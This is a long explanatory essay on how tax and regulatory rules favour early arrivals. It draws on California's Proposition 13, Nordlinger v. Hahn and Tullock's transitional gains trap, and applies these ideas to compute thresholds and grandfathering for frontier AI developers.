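# Tax and Regulatory Advantages for Early AI Developers: What Property Tax Caps and Grandfathering Show

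## How a law can favour those who came first

Some laws treat people or firms better because they arrived early. A property tax may stay low for people who bought a house before prices rose, and a safety rule may exempt factories already running when it takes effect. Legislatures have passed such laws for decades in property tax, pollution control and licensing. Similar advantages could arise in artificial intelligence (AI), where governments are writing their first tax breaks and safety rules while only a handful of companies can build the most capable systems.

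Two hypothetical firms, A and B, build identical small factories and serve the same customers. Each expects to sell $10 million of goods a year and spend $9 million making them, for a profit of $1 million. Firm A opens in December. On 1 January, a law takes effect that requires new factories to run a filter costing $400,000 a year but exempts those already open. Firm B opens later that month, so it earns $600,000 a year while A earns $1 million. Over ten years, B spends $4 million more than A. If the filter cost $1.1 million a year, B would lose money and do better not to open, leaving A with one fewer competitor.

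A is the incumbent, the firm already in place when the rule takes effect, and B is the entrant, the firm that arrives afterwards. An owner of a house or a piece of land can also be either. If A's advantage lasts, it is a case of legal lock-in, in which early arrivals keep an advantage they got from the law rather than won in the market.

Suppose A sells its factory and the exemption stays with the building. A buyer will pay more for A's factory than for B's, because it comes with a saving of $400,000 a year. How much more depends on how long the saving lasts and on the interest rate, since money due later is worth less today. For example, $100,000 due in a year is worth $94,340 now at 6 per cent interest, according to the Lincoln Institute of Land Policy's *Glossary*. A saving of s a year for T years at interest rate r is worth s × (1 − (1 + r)^−T) / r today. At 6 per cent, A's exemption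 is worth about $2.9 million if it lasts ten years and $6.7 million if it lasts for ever.

Economists call this capitalisation, meaning that the value of a future tax or legal advantage is built into the price of the asset that carries it. *Who Pays the Property Tax?* (Zodrow, 2006) explains, for land and houses, that the gain or loss in principle falls on whoever owns the asset when the rule changes. A therefore receives the $2.9 million, while the buyer pays for the exemption in full and ends up no better off than B. Prices can move even before the law changes, because a change in the odds of a future reform is enough to raise or lower an investment's value, as *Transition Policy* (Kaplow, 2003) notes in passing.

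### A market lead, a fixed cost and a privilege of date

An incumbent can have a market lead that does not come from any law. It may produce more cheaply because it produces more, hold data that nobody else has, or serve customers who would lose time and money by moving to a rival (their switching costs). In AI, such a lead can reinforce itself. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes a loop in which computing power yields better models, better models attract customers, and revenue from those customers pays for more computing power. However, smaller models, rented cloud capacity and "open-weight" releases, which anyone may download, lower some barriers to entry, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026).

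A fixed compliance cost, which is a cost of obeying a rule that is about the same for small and large firms, favours firms for their size rather than their date of arrival. If every company in an industry must publish an audited safety report that costs $400,000 a year, a firm with $10 million in sales spends 4 per cent of its sales on the report, and a firm with $1 billion spends 0.04 per cent. A small firm that opened twenty years ago spends the same 4 per cent as a new firm with equal sales. But incumbents are usually bigger than entrants, so the burden tends to fall more heavily on entrants, as it would under a law that favoured early arrivals, and people easily mistake one for the other.

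The filter law in the opening example gives A a privilege based on its date of arrival. Applying the law to everyone alike would remove that privilege, but a fixed compliance cost would still weigh on small firms. A market lead would remain even if the law were repealed. A cheaper report or an exemption for small firms would help with the fixed cost, but not with a rule that favours old factories over new ones.

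Economists have long disagreed about what counts as a "barrier to entry", and their disagreement involves this same distinction. Schmalensee (2004), in *Sunk Costs and Antitrust Barriers to Entry*, sets out the two main definitions. George Stigler defined a barrier as a cost that a firm must bear to enter an industry but that firms already inside do not bear. By that definition, A's exemption creates a barrier but the audit that everyone pays for does not. Joe Bain instead measured barriers by how far established firms can keep their prices above the lowest achievable average cost without attracting newcomers. By that standard, even a cost that every firm bears can be a barrier, at least when it is sunk, meaning that a firm cannot get the money back by leaving.

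The three can also compound one another. McAfee, Mialon and Williams, in *Technical Appendix to "What Is a Barrier to Entry?"*, model a market in which brand loyalty alone delays a newcomer. Economies of scale, which can come from fixed costs, cause no delay on their own but lengthen the delay that loyalty causes. If that carries over to regulation, the same compliance bill could matter much more where customers are reluctant to switch than where they switch freely.

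### Four tests of an early advantage

Knowing that a privilege exists says little about whether it matters. Four tests help.

The **size** of the advantage matters relative to the entrant's costs and profits. For B, $400,000 is two-fifths of the profit it could have hoped for, a serious loss that still leaves the business worth running. For some purposes, the gap between A and B is the wrong thing to measure. In one of Schmalensee's models, firms compete by choosing how much to produce, demand is Q = 1 − P (quantity sold falls as price rises), production itself costs nothing, and each entrant must first pay an unrecoverable sum F. With one incumbent already in the market, N entrants can all make a profit only if F is less than 1/(N + 2)². One entrant fits if F is below 1/9, and two fit if it is below 1/16. The formula does not include what the incumbent paid. So when a charge is paid once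 and up front, excusing the incumbent makes it richer but does not keep entrants out. Whether they stay out depends on their own bill compared with what the market can yield.

Running costs work differently. In another of Schmalensee's models, with the same demand and no up-front charge, an entrant stays out if its unit cost is above (u + 1)/2, where u is the incumbent's unit cost. If the incumbent's cost is 0.4, the limit is 0.7. If an exemption from some charge lowers the incumbent's cost to 0.2, the limit drops to 0.6, and an entrant with a cost of 0.65, which could have competed before, no longer can. The difference between the two firms' costs keeps the entrant out, so it is worth finding out early whether a privilege lifts a one-time burden or a recurring one on each unit of output.

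One way to assess an advantage for early arrivals is to compare how long it lasts with the life of the asset. Carlton, in *Barriers To Entry*, argues that asking whether a barrier exists is less useful than asking how fast entry erodes profits. Shavell (2008), in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, gives a reason to consider the asset's life as well. The paper defends some favours to early arrivals with the example of a factory that installed a smoke scrubber five years ago, before a better one came on the market. A new factory should install the better scrubber. The old factory would have to buy it, tear out the working one and perhaps rebuild around it, all for a small further cut in smoke, which may not be worth the money. This argument applies only to things that last, so it gives no reason to excuse anyone from inspecting a tank more often, and it no longer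 protects the old factory once its scrubber wears out.

An exemption with an end date can also keep much of the value of a permanent one. At 6 per cent interest, a ten-year exemption is worth 44 per cent as much.

A law may let the holder of an advantage sell it, leave it to heirs or carry it over to a successor product. An advantage that can be passed on can outlast everyone who originally had a claim to it, instead of benefiting only its first holder. Some American property tax systems let homeowners take a tax saving with them to a new house, which the Lincoln Institute of Land Policy calls portability. The equivalent for a manufacturer would be an exemption that also covered its next model.

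A legal privilege for those who came first may end on a set date, with a sale or with a major rebuilding. A sunset clause ends the privilege on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A sale ends it under acquisition-value assessment, the system California has used since Proposition 13. Under that system, an owner pays tax on what the property cost when bought, with small yearly increases, until a resale resets the taxable value to market value. If the law names no event, the privilege lasts until there are enough votes to repeal it.

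### How companies build AI models

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training, the process that sets these weights, in stages. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, the developer feeds the model enormous quantities of text, images or other data. Post-training then refines the result for particular uses. After release, developers keep improving a model by further training, usually without repeating the expensive first stage. Several products with different version numbers can therefore share one pre-trained base, and it is not obvious which of them are new models and which are old ones with changes. If a law exempts "existing models", the result of the transfer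 test depends on that distinction.

Training is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one arithmetic operation by a computer. People also write FLOPS for operations per second. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a paper on computing as national power, compares the total to a stock and the rate to a flow. Laws mostly use the total, and a common figure is 10^26, a one followed by twenty-six zeros. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use a method that can roughly convert this figure into money. They divide the total by the operations a chip actually completes in an hour, then multiply by the rent for a chip-hour. If Nvidia's H800 chip works at a quarter of its peak speed and rents for $2 an hour, both within the ranges they use for pre-training, 10^26 operations need about 112 million chip-hours, or 50,000 chips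 for three months, and cost about $225 million.

That figure covers only the final training run. According to Denain and Wu, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and only about a tenth of that went to the final runs of the models it released. The rest paid for experiments and other groundwork. A rival who learns from the leaders which ideas work might avoid much of that spending, but Denain and Wu's figures cover only three companies, too few to show how much.

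Few companies can pay such sums, and the sums are growing. *Trends in AI*, from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the computing used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 and the cost of training 3.5-fold. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the typical up-front price of a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion, and reports that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz used the company's share filing to put its commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic and OpenAI own very little of this hardware and rent most of it from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A tax privilege on a data centre therefore goes first to the building's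 owner and reaches the developer, if at all, through a lower rent.

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, but laws define the term differently. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) applies it to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broad general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later modifications. A developer counts as "large", and has heavier duties, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Other definitions change with the field. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* counts a model as frontier if it ranked among the top ten by training computing when it was released, while *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the term by capability and sets no numerical threshold. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year,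 they will be twenty-five times as large in two years, and a fixed threshold that once covered only the leaders will also cover latecomers well behind them. California addresses this with a yearly review, in which a state department recommends whether to update the definitions.

California also had to decide how to treat new versions of existing models. A frontier developer must publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. Large developers write their own safety frameworks, which must describe how they decide when a change is big enough to count as substantial.

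### Three kinds of rule

Any new rule affects some investments that have already been made. Kaplow gives the example of an investment that pays out evenly over thirty years. If the tax on it changes after the first year, the new rule covers the other twenty-nine, even though it formally applies only to the future. A legislature can compensate the investor, phase the change in, apply it at once, or use grandfathering, which exempts what already exists from the new rule, wholly or for a time.

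A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a model or its developer takes on extra duties. Licensing forbids an activity until an authority approves it. Neither has to mention a date, but both can favour incumbents. A threshold does so if complying with the extra duties is a fixed cost that incumbents can spread over more sales. A licensing law favours firms for having started earlier if it exempts those already in business from applying. It also matters who drafts the details, because regulated firms may shape a rule to serve themselves over the public, which economists call regulatory capture.

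## Property taxes based on the date of purchase

California has taxed early and late buyers of property differently since 1978, long enough for economists to measure the effects. That June, voters approved Proposition 13, an amendment to the state constitution that ties the tax on land and buildings to what the owner paid for them. The median price of an existing home had risen from $31,530 in 1973 to $62,430 in 1977, according to the U.S. Supreme Court. Counties taxed property on its market value, so some owners' tax bills doubled or tripled while their incomes lagged far behind.

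### How Proposition 13 works

Before 1978, local governments set their own rates, which together averaged 2.67 per cent of market value a year, according to *Common Claims About Proposition 13* (2016), a report by the state's Legislative Analyst's Office. Proposition 13 capped the total at 1 per cent, with some exceptions for repaying public debt. It also replaced market value with a taxable value that starts at the purchase price or, for people who already owned in 1978, at the property's 1975 value. Each year the taxable value rises by inflation or 2 per cent, whichever is lower. When the owner sells, it resets to the new price. New construction also brings a reassessment. The rule covers shops, factories, offices and empty land as well as homes.

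If inflation is at least 2 per cent every year, an owner who bought at price P and has held the property for n years pays

annual tax = 0.01 × P × 1.02^n

If market prices have risen at a rate of g a year, someone who buys an identical property today pays 0.01 × P × (1 + g)^n in tax. The new buyer's bill is therefore ((1 + g) / 1.02)^n times the neighbour's, regardless of P.

Suppose someone bought a home for $200,000 thirty years ago and prices have risen by 6 per cent a year. The county now taxes that home on about $362,000, for a bill of $3,623. An identical home next door sells for about $1.15 million, and its buyer owes $11,487. The gap takes time to open:

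| Years since the first purchase | Long-time owner's bill | New buyer's bill | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2,000 | $2,000 | 1.0 |
| 10 | $2,438 | $3,582 | 1.5 |
| 20 | $2,972 | $6,414 | 2.2 |
| 30 | $3,623 | $11,487 | 3.2 |

Real cases can be more extreme. In 2003 the investor Warren Buffett paid $14,410 in property tax on a $500,000 home in Nebraska and $2,264 on a $4 million home in California, as Wasi and White recount in *Property Tax Limitations and Mobility* (2005). They also point out that owners gain when prices rise without bearing the full loss when they fall, because an owner can apply for a lower assessment if a home's market value drops below its taxable value.

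California's 1 per cent property tax rate helps both new and long-time owners, but only the assessment rule favours people who bought early. Research on the state's low property taxes does not always separate the effects of the rate from those of the assessment rule.

### Who pays more

Florida voters approved a similar cap in 1992. Since 1995, a homeowner's taxable value there has risen by no more than inflation or 3 per cent a year, whichever is lower, until the next sale. According to DeBoer and Langley's *50-State Property Tax Comparison Study* (2026), ten other states limit increases on individual properties in at least some places. They estimated the tax on a median-priced home in 31 cities with such limits. In Miami, a new buyer owes $10,024 a year, 3.2 times the $3,166 owed by the owner of an equally valuable home bought in 2012. In Los Angeles, a new buyer owes $11,172 and an owner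 of fourteen years owes $5,212. In most Texan cities the two bills were identical, because Texas lets taxable values rise by up to 10 per cent a year and the limit had almost no effect in 2025. A cap on increases therefore gives longtime owners little advantage unless prices rise faster than the cap for years.

These figures describe an average owner, and individual bills vary more. The Legislative Analyst's Office found that 2014 bills ranged from $1,350 to $7,500 among Bay Area homeowners aged 45 to 55 with incomes of $80,000 to $90,000 and homes worth about $600,000. Within any income group, the tax saving is roughly proportional to the value of the home. But richer households own more homes, and more expensive ones, so households with incomes above $80,000 receive about two-thirds of homeowners' total savings.

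Newcomers also pay charges that a comparison of property tax bills leaves out. Proposition 13 immediately cut property tax payments by roughly 60 per cent, and local governments turned to other revenue, including charges on new buildings. The median fee that cities charge builders for each residential permit rose by almost 150 per cent between 1991 and the Office's report. Another charge, the Mello-Roos assessment, funds roads and other works in new developments. It needs the approval of local voters or landowners, but the developer usually still owns all the land and can approve it alone. People who buy the finished homes then pay an assessment they had no vote on. Newer local governments are also at a disadvantage, because those formed after 1978 could not get a share of the 1 per cent tax.

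A cap may also raise house prices. Strickland and Overstreet (2025), in *Rent Control for Homeowners?*, expected demand to rise at once, because buyers would pay more for a home whose future tax is limited. They expected supply to shrink gradually, as owners stayed put and cities favoured shops, which bring in sales tax, over housing. They tested this with synthetic control, which uses a weighted mix of other places to estimate what would have happened in a state without the change. They found that Proposition 13 raised housing costs in California after 1993, by more than 50 per cent at the peak on their measure. In Florida they found no effect before 2008.

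The effect appeared fifteen years after the law, so it could easily have other causes specific to California, and the absence of a similar effect in Florida counts against a general rule. Part of the proposed mechanism also looks weak. The Legislative Analyst's Office compared 73 pairs of similar Californian cities that received different shares of the property tax. If low shares discouraged cities from permitting housing, the city with the lower share in each pair should have permitted less, but in almost two-thirds of the pairs it permitted more.

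### Who stays put

An owner who moves gives up the old taxable value and starts again at today's price. Wasi and White treat this as an addition to the cost of moving, in a model they adapt from O'Sullivan, Sexton and Sheffrin. A home suits its household a little less each year, at a rate d, because the building ages or the family changes. Moving costs a fixed amount C. If p is the price of a unit of housing that is worth 1 to the household, the best length of stay is

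i = √(2C / (d(1 − p)))

The ideal stay grows with the square root of the cost of moving, so a 20 per cent rise in that cost lengthens the stay by only about 10 per cent.

To measure the effect of California's property tax cap, Wasi and White compared how long people stayed in their homes in California and in other states between 1970 and 2000. In the published version, the average owner's stay lengthened by 0.66 years, or 6 per cent, relative to the comparison states. Stays lengthened more where the tax savings were larger, from a quarter of a year in inland cities such as Fresno to one year in Los Angeles and about two years in the Bay Area. This pattern is better evidence than the average, since a statewide change in habits would not obviously match local tax savings. The average is less certain because the working paper, which used Texas and Florida for comparison, had put it at 1.04 years,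 and Florida's own cap had taken effect five years before the period ended.

People debating Proposition 13 also cite a much larger figure. The share of California properties sold in a year fell from 16 per cent in 1977–78 to 5 per cent in 2014–15, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office. But 1977–78 was during a housing boom, and the Office says an ageing population and rising prices may also have contributed to the decline.

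The clearest evidence that the tax discourages moving comes from an exception for older homeowners. California lets those aged 55 and over carry their low taxable value to a replacement home, which at the time of the studies had to be worth no more than the old one. Homeowners aged 54 and 55 are alike in most other ways, so a jump in moves at 55 is probably due to the tax. The Office found that 55-year-olds were around 20 per cent more likely to move in 2014 than 54-year-olds, and Ferreira (2010), in *You Can Take It With You*, put the difference at about 25 per cent. Some of the 55-year-olds had delayed a move until they qualified, so the jump exaggerates how many moves the tax prevents altogether. It does show that owners know what their low assessment is worth and plan around it.

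When older owners stay longer, younger households may find fewer homes to buy. Coven, Golder and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Property Taxes and Housing Allocation Under Financial Constraints*, using a simulated population of Californian households that earn, save, borrow, buy or rent, and grow old. Their main experiment raises the tax rate for everyone from 0.8 to 2 per cent of market value, the rate in Texas. House prices fall by 12.6 per cent, ownership among people aged 25 to 44 rises by 0.3 percentage points, and ownership among those over 65 falls by 6.2 points. Because the experiment does not change the assessment cap, these results show the effect of low property taxes in general, not of favouring early buyers.

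A separate run of the model keeps the tax rate unchanged and adds a 2 per cent cap like California's. Ownership falls by 3.86 percentage points among people aged 25 to 34, or about one in eight of the young owners in the model, and rises by 4.82 points among people aged 75 and over. Prices rise by 2.2 per cent and tax revenue falls by 19 per cent. The average household still gains the equivalent of 0.23 per cent of its consumption, while the youngest group loses 0.13 per cent. The average gain depends heavily on Coven and colleagues' assumption that a dollar of public services is worth 46 cents, which limits the harm to households from the lost revenue. The shift in ownership from young to old agrees with the evidence on moving, though its exact size depends on the model.

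### Few signs of fewer new businesses

The tax gap between early and late arrivals is as wide for firms as it is for homeowners. The Legislative Analyst's Office found that in Los Angeles County in 2015, a typical new owner of commercial property paid $2.69 per square foot a year in property tax. Owners of ten years or more paid $1.18, and owners of twenty years or more paid $0.87. If this kind of legal advantage keeps competitors out, it should do so here, because new owners pay about three times as much as the longest-standing owners and the law has been in place for decades.

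The Office looked for that effect and found little evidence of it. It sorted zip codes in Los Angeles, Sacramento and San Mateo counties by how long owners had held their commercial property. If the tax gap discouraged new firms, fewer should have started in areas with many long-time owners. In Los Angeles and San Mateo, those areas had more new business registrations than other areas and about the same number of new employers.

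One possible reason is that the tax is small relative to profits. A study the Office cites found that the average Californian business paid less than 5 per cent of its profits in property tax in 2014. A newcomer paying twice that share would lose only another 5 per cent of its profit, whereas firm B in the opening example lost 40 per cent to its filter. The Office also notes that many businesses lease their premises. A landlord with a low assessment does not have to share the saving, and where space is scarce, old and new tenants are likely to face the same market rent. The landowner then keeps the saving, and two competing tenants may have no advantage over each other.

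Economic theory suggests a further reason, which the Office does not give. A shop's property tax does not depend on how much it sells, so the tax should work much like the up-front charge in Schmalensee's model, where exempting the incumbent did not keep entrants out. A lower tax gives the old shop no extra reason to cut its prices. The savings might help it survive a bad year or a price war, but that is a weaker advantage than producing each unit more cheaply.

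The comparison by zip code has serious limits, however. Areas where owners keep their property for decades may be good places to do business, and could attract new firms despite the tax. Registrations record only that someone created a company, not whether it bought a building, how large it grew or whether it survived. Most new firms own no property, so a strong effect on the few that must buy land, such as factories or car dealers, could be too diluted to detect in the total. And because Proposition 13 applies to every zip code in the state, the comparison misses businesses that the tax kept out of California entirely. The result is decent evidence against a large effect on business creation in general, but there could still be a real effect in industries that use a lot of land.

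Any harm may also come from who holds the sites and how they use them. The Office followed vacant lots in the same three counties over ten years. Owners who had held their lots for five to ten years built on 8 per cent of them, while those who had held theirs for 20 to 25 years built on 2 per cent. Some of that difference arises because people often buy land to build on it soon. But when the Office compared neighbouring lots, which share a location and a local market, a lot held 20 to 25 years longer than its neighbour was still 69 per cent less likely to be developed. A low tax bill makes it cheap to leave land idle. Good sites can therefore stay with owners who have little reason to use or sell them, even while new firms continue to appear.

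### Nordlinger v. Hahn

Stephanie Nordlinger, a Los Angeles lawyer who had been renting an apartment, bought a house in the Baldwin Hills neighbourhood for $170,000 in November 1988. The county reset its taxable value and billed her $1,701 for the year. She then learned that the owner of a same-sized house a block away owed $358.20, because that house was assessed at its 1975 value plus the small yearly increases. Her bill was within a few dollars of the general tax on a $2.1 million beachfront house in Malibu whose owner had bought before 1976. She sued, arguing that the system violated the Equal Protection Clause of the U.S. Constitution, which restricts how far a state may treat similar people differently.

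In *Nordlinger v. Hahn* (1992), eight of the nine justices ruled against Nordlinger. Courts uphold a tax law that distinguishes between taxpayers if there is a plausible policy reason for the distinction. Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for the majority, gave two reasons.

The first was stability. A state may want to preserve neighbourhoods, and a tax that does not rise with the market helps settled residents stay. The second was reliance, the idea that people who have already acted on certain expectations deserve more protection than people who have not. A buyer knows the future tax before signing and can walk away, but an existing owner cannot undo the purchase and might have to sell the home or cut back on food to pay a tax that rises without limit. Blackmun thought a state could treat losing a home as a greater harm than never being able to buy one.

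Justice John Paul Stevens, the lone dissenter, agreed that preserving neighbourhoods was a legitimate aim but thought Proposition 13 was far too broad a way to pursue it. Some early buyers on fixed incomes needed help, and California already had programmes for them. Proposition 13 gave the same help to all 9.8 million property owners in the state, whatever their means. Homes made up less than half of the market value of taxable property in Los Angeles County, so owners of offices, factories and empty land received much of the benefit. Stevens saw no public interest in giving established businesses a tax privilege that discouraged the sale of commercial sites and hampered new competitors.

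He found the reliance argument circular. Long-time owners expect low taxes because of Proposition 13 itself. If a law could be justified by the expectations it created, almost any privilege for early arrivals could be justified the same way.

Stevens has the stronger argument about anyone who bought after 1978, but he does not fully answer the majority's point about earlier buyers. People who bought before the boom had already put money into their houses when they faced tax bills that nobody could have foreseen. That is a reason to protect them from sudden increases, for instance by letting them postpone the tax until they sell. It is harder to justify charging their neighbours five times as much for decades on the same grounds.

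The ruling settled only whether the system was legal. Nordlinger's side had also argued that the system put start-up businesses that need property at a severe disadvantage, but the majority left that complaint to the voters. Blackmun said from the bench that the system was "distasteful, unwise and not likely to be copied by others" (Los Angeles Times, 1992), but Florida copied it the same year.

### Do newcomers get a lower price in return?

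In the economic version of Blackmun's point about the informed buyer, the higher tax bill should lower the price of the property (capitalisation), so that newcomers lose nothing.

Buyers take property tax into account when they can see it. Coven and colleagues studied North Carolina, where counties reassess whole areas on a schedule set in advance, and found that a one-percentage-point increase in the tax rate lowers house prices by 22.6 per cent.

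In Michigan, a home buyer inherits the seller's low taxable value for a short time before it resets. A tax saving that lasts one year is worth far less than a permanent one, so a buyer who doesn't know about the reset can overpay. Bradley (2017), in *Inattention to Deferred Increases in Tax Bases*, compared the prices of similar homes that happened to have different tax bills. Buyers largely overlooked the coming increase, even though it was certain and the law was public, and they overpaid sellers by nearly $10,000 on the average home.

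Even a perfectly informed buyer in California may not get a bargain. The buyer of the $1.15 million home in the earlier example owes 1 per cent of market value in the first year, the same as under an ordinary 1 per cent tax with no cap. After that the cap protects the buyer too, which makes the home worth more and should raise its price. Prices did rise in the capped version of Coven and colleagues' model, and Strickland and Overstreet's results for California suggest the same effect. The newcomer therefore loses from the higher price, from the fees and other taxes that replace the missing revenue, and from having fewer homes to choose from. Little of the loss comes from being charged more than an ordinary tax would charge.

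The freedom not to buy is less reassuring for a business than Blackmun supposed. A shopkeeper who decides the tax is too high and does not buy avoids a bad investment, but the shop across the street also faces one fewer competitor.

### Passing the low assessment on

Because the tax advantage ends when a property is sold, it should fade as owners move or die. California slowed this by exempting some transfers within families. By the time of Nordlinger's case, parents could pass their main home and up to $1 million of other property to their children without triggering a tax reassessment. The majority accepted this as a way to keep families and neighbourhoods together. Stevens objected that families could use the exemption repeatedly to pass the windfall from one generation to the next.

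The arithmetic supports his claim. If the $200,000 home stays in one family for sixty years at the same growth rates, its tax bill reaches $6,562, while the buyer of an identical home owes $65,975, so the ratio between the bills grows from about three to about ten. The Opportunity Institute's *Unjust Legacy* reports that the actual average home value in California has risen by 660 per cent since 1980, whereas forty years of 2 per cent increases raise a taxable value by 121 per cent.

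Neither defence of the system fits heirs well. They did not commit their savings in the expectation of a low tax, as an existing owner might have, and they got no discount on the price because they did not buy the house. The remaining argument is that a family should be able to stay in its home, which does not apply to a house that the heirs rent out.

Proposition 19, which voters narrowly approved in November 2020, confined the exemption more or less to that case. Since February 2021, a child has kept the parent's taxable value only if the home was the parent's main residence and becomes the child's. Family farms have their own exception, but rental houses, holiday homes and business premises reset to market value. The child keeps the whole saving if the market value exceeds the old taxable value by no more than $1 million, a limit the state adjusts over time. Any excess is added to the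 taxable value. In the thirty-year example the difference is about $786,000, so a child who moves in pays $3,623 and one who rents the house out pays $11,487. If the limit were still $1 million at a second handover in year sixty, the bill would jump from $6,562 to about $56,000.

The same measure made the privilege easier to keep during the owner's lifetime. Homeowners over 55 may now transfer their taxable value to a new home anywhere in the state, up to three times. If the new home is more expensive, the taxable value is adjusted upward.

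A company can keep property without ever having to pass it to heirs. California reassesses a company's property when a single buyer gains control of the company, but not when its shares are traded in the ordinary way, so a large listed company could in principle keep a 1975 valuation indefinitely. Most commercial owners sell much sooner. The Legislative Analyst's Office found that commercial and industrial property across the state changes hands about as often as housing does. In San Diego County, the typical commercial or industrial property had gone ten years since its last reassessment, compared with fourteen for residential property. On the same ballot as Proposition 19, Californians rejected a proposal to tax large commercial properties at market value.

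## Why early advantages are hard to remove

Proposition 13 has lasted almost half a century, although new owners arrive every year and pay more tax than their neighbours. In a 1975 article, "The Transitional Gains Trap", the economist Gordon Tullock gave one explanation for why privileges like this last. He argued that a privilege can be very painful to repeal even after it has stopped enriching anyone.

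### How the trap works

Tullock regarded granting privileges to influential groups as one of the main things modern governments do (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2017). Suppose a city allows only 1,000 taxis, gives the licences free to drivers already working, and lets them sell the licences later. Because cabs are scarce, fares rise, and each licence adds $10,000 a year to its holder's income.

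The licence then has a market price. If similar investments return 5 per cent a year and everyone expects the limit to last for ever, a buyer will pay up to $200,000, because 5 per cent of $200,000 is $10,000. A driver who got the licence for nothing can sell it for that amount, but the buyer then earns only the normal return. Once the first drivers have sold, passengers still pay the higher fares, though nobody makes an unusual profit from those fares.

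If the city scraps the limit, the licence becomes worthless. The buyer loses $200,000, while the first holder keeps the money from the sale. Tullock wrote that later holders "usually will be injured by cancellation of the original gift" (quoted in Moorhouse, 1984, *Is Tullock Correct about Sunday Closing Laws?*). The city can either keep fares too high or impose a heavy loss on people who never received a windfall. The main lesson of *Liquor traps* (2013), a post on the economics blog Offsetting Behaviour, is that governments should never create such privileges.

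Early gains can also disappear when there is nothing to sell. In *Transitional Gains and Transfers*, Tullock (1986) discussed a plan to share Alaska's oil revenue among its residents in cash. He expected many people to move in from other states, which would reduce the payment per person, lower wages and raise rents. Most of the gain would have gone to those who were there early on.

Munger (2018), in *Tullock and the welfare costs of corruption*, applies the argument to illegal privileges. He cites a report from India that a junior engineer's post in a development authority cost 10 million rupees in bribes, because the engineer could then collect bribes from builders. Someone who has paid that much will see an anti-corruption drive as the loss of an investment.

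California's tax cap only partly fits the theory. A taxi licence keeps its value when sold, but a low assessment is lost at most sales, so the buyer does not pay the seller for it. Buyers do, however, soon gain an advantage over those who buy later. In the earlier example of the $200,000 home, an owner of ten years pays $1,144 a year less than a new buyer. People who were at a disadvantage when they bought therefore come to have a reason to defend the cap.

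### Few winners and many payers

The trap explains why repeal hurts, but many laws pass even though they hurt someone. A second reason privileges last is that they usually benefit a few people while burdening many.

Suppose the taxi limit costs the city's 500,000 passengers $12 million a year. Licence holders receive $10 million of that, and the other $2 million is the value of rides that people no longer take. Each passenger loses only $24 a year, too little to justify an evening at a council meeting, but each holder has $200,000 at stake and so has good reason to attend. The economist Mancur Olson made this argument about small groups in general, and Econlib's *Popcorn Pork* (2012) applies it to a subsidy for popcorn growers that few other people would notice.

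Lobbies can spend far less to win a privilege than the privilege costs the public. Tullock (1997), in *The Political Economy of Administered Decisions*, estimated that American dairy policy cost milk drinkers $500 million a year, while the dairy lobby gave campaigns roughly $1 million per election. He found it hard to explain why privileges came so cheap. Part of his answer was that lobbying resembles a lottery. Most groups spend money and get nothing, so the winners' spending understates the total spent on lobbying.

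Many of the people who will pay for an early advantage also have no say in it yet. Someone who will move to a city in ten years cannot vote on its taxi limit today, and a company that does not yet exist cannot hire a lobbyist. This matters most when a privilege depends on date of arrival, because later arrivals are the ones who pay for it.

### Buying out, phasing out and pricing in

In principle, a government can remove an advantage by buying out the people who hold it. Buying back all 1,000 licences at $200,000 each would cost the city $200 million. If it borrowed the money at 5 per cent, it would pay $10 million a year in interest, or $20 per passenger. Each passenger would save $24 and so end up $4 better off, and no licence holder would lose anything.

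However, taxes discourage some work and spending, and if that damage came to more than 20 cents for each dollar raised, the buyout would cost the public more than it saved. If the gap between what passengers lose and what holders gain were larger, the buyout could be worthwhile even with more damage from taxes.

Politics also makes these advantages hard to remove. Offsetting Behaviour points out that voters often do not understand a hidden transfer and oppose measures that would make them better off. They easily notice a $20 tax to pay off taxi investors, but not the $24 hidden in fares. Munger adds that people may not trust a government's promise to compensate them over many years, because they must first give up their privilege, and with it the power to make the government keep its word. An immediate cash payment avoids this problem but requires the whole sum at once.

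The city could also announce that the limit will end in twenty years. At 5 per cent interest, a licence that adds $10,000 a year for twenty years is worth about $124,600, so its holder loses roughly $75,400 on the day of the announcement instead of $200,000. Anyone who buys later pays a price that reflects the remaining years and loses nothing when the limit ends.

Firms regularly buy assets that are certain to lose value, such as lorries and leases, at prices that allow for their limited life. This weakens the objection to phasing out in Kay's (2004) *Nobody wins when there are too few taxis*, which asked who would buy such an asset. The more serious problem with phasing out is that holders have twenty years to lobby for an extension. If buyers expect them to succeed, the price will stay high and the trap will remain.

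Buyers may also have allowed for repeal from the start. Let h be the chance each year that the city abolishes the licence without compensation, just after the holder has collected that year's $10,000. At interest rate r, the price P must satisfy

P × (1 + r) = 10,000 + (1 − h) × P

which gives P = 10,000 / (r + h). With r at 5 per cent and h also at 5 per cent, the licence sells for $100,000. Its buyer earns 10 per cent a year for as long as it lasts, and the extra 5 per cent is payment for the risk. Tullock made a similar allowance in the Alaskan case, where newcomers would discount payments they thought might stop.

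This weakens the buyer's claim to compensation, since the low price already included some. If the government routinely compensated holders for repeal, prices would rise again because buyers would no longer need a discount for the risk. But the discount does little to make repeal easier, because a holder who knowingly took the risk still loses $100,000 on the day of repeal and will spend money to prevent it.

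### Close votes since 1900

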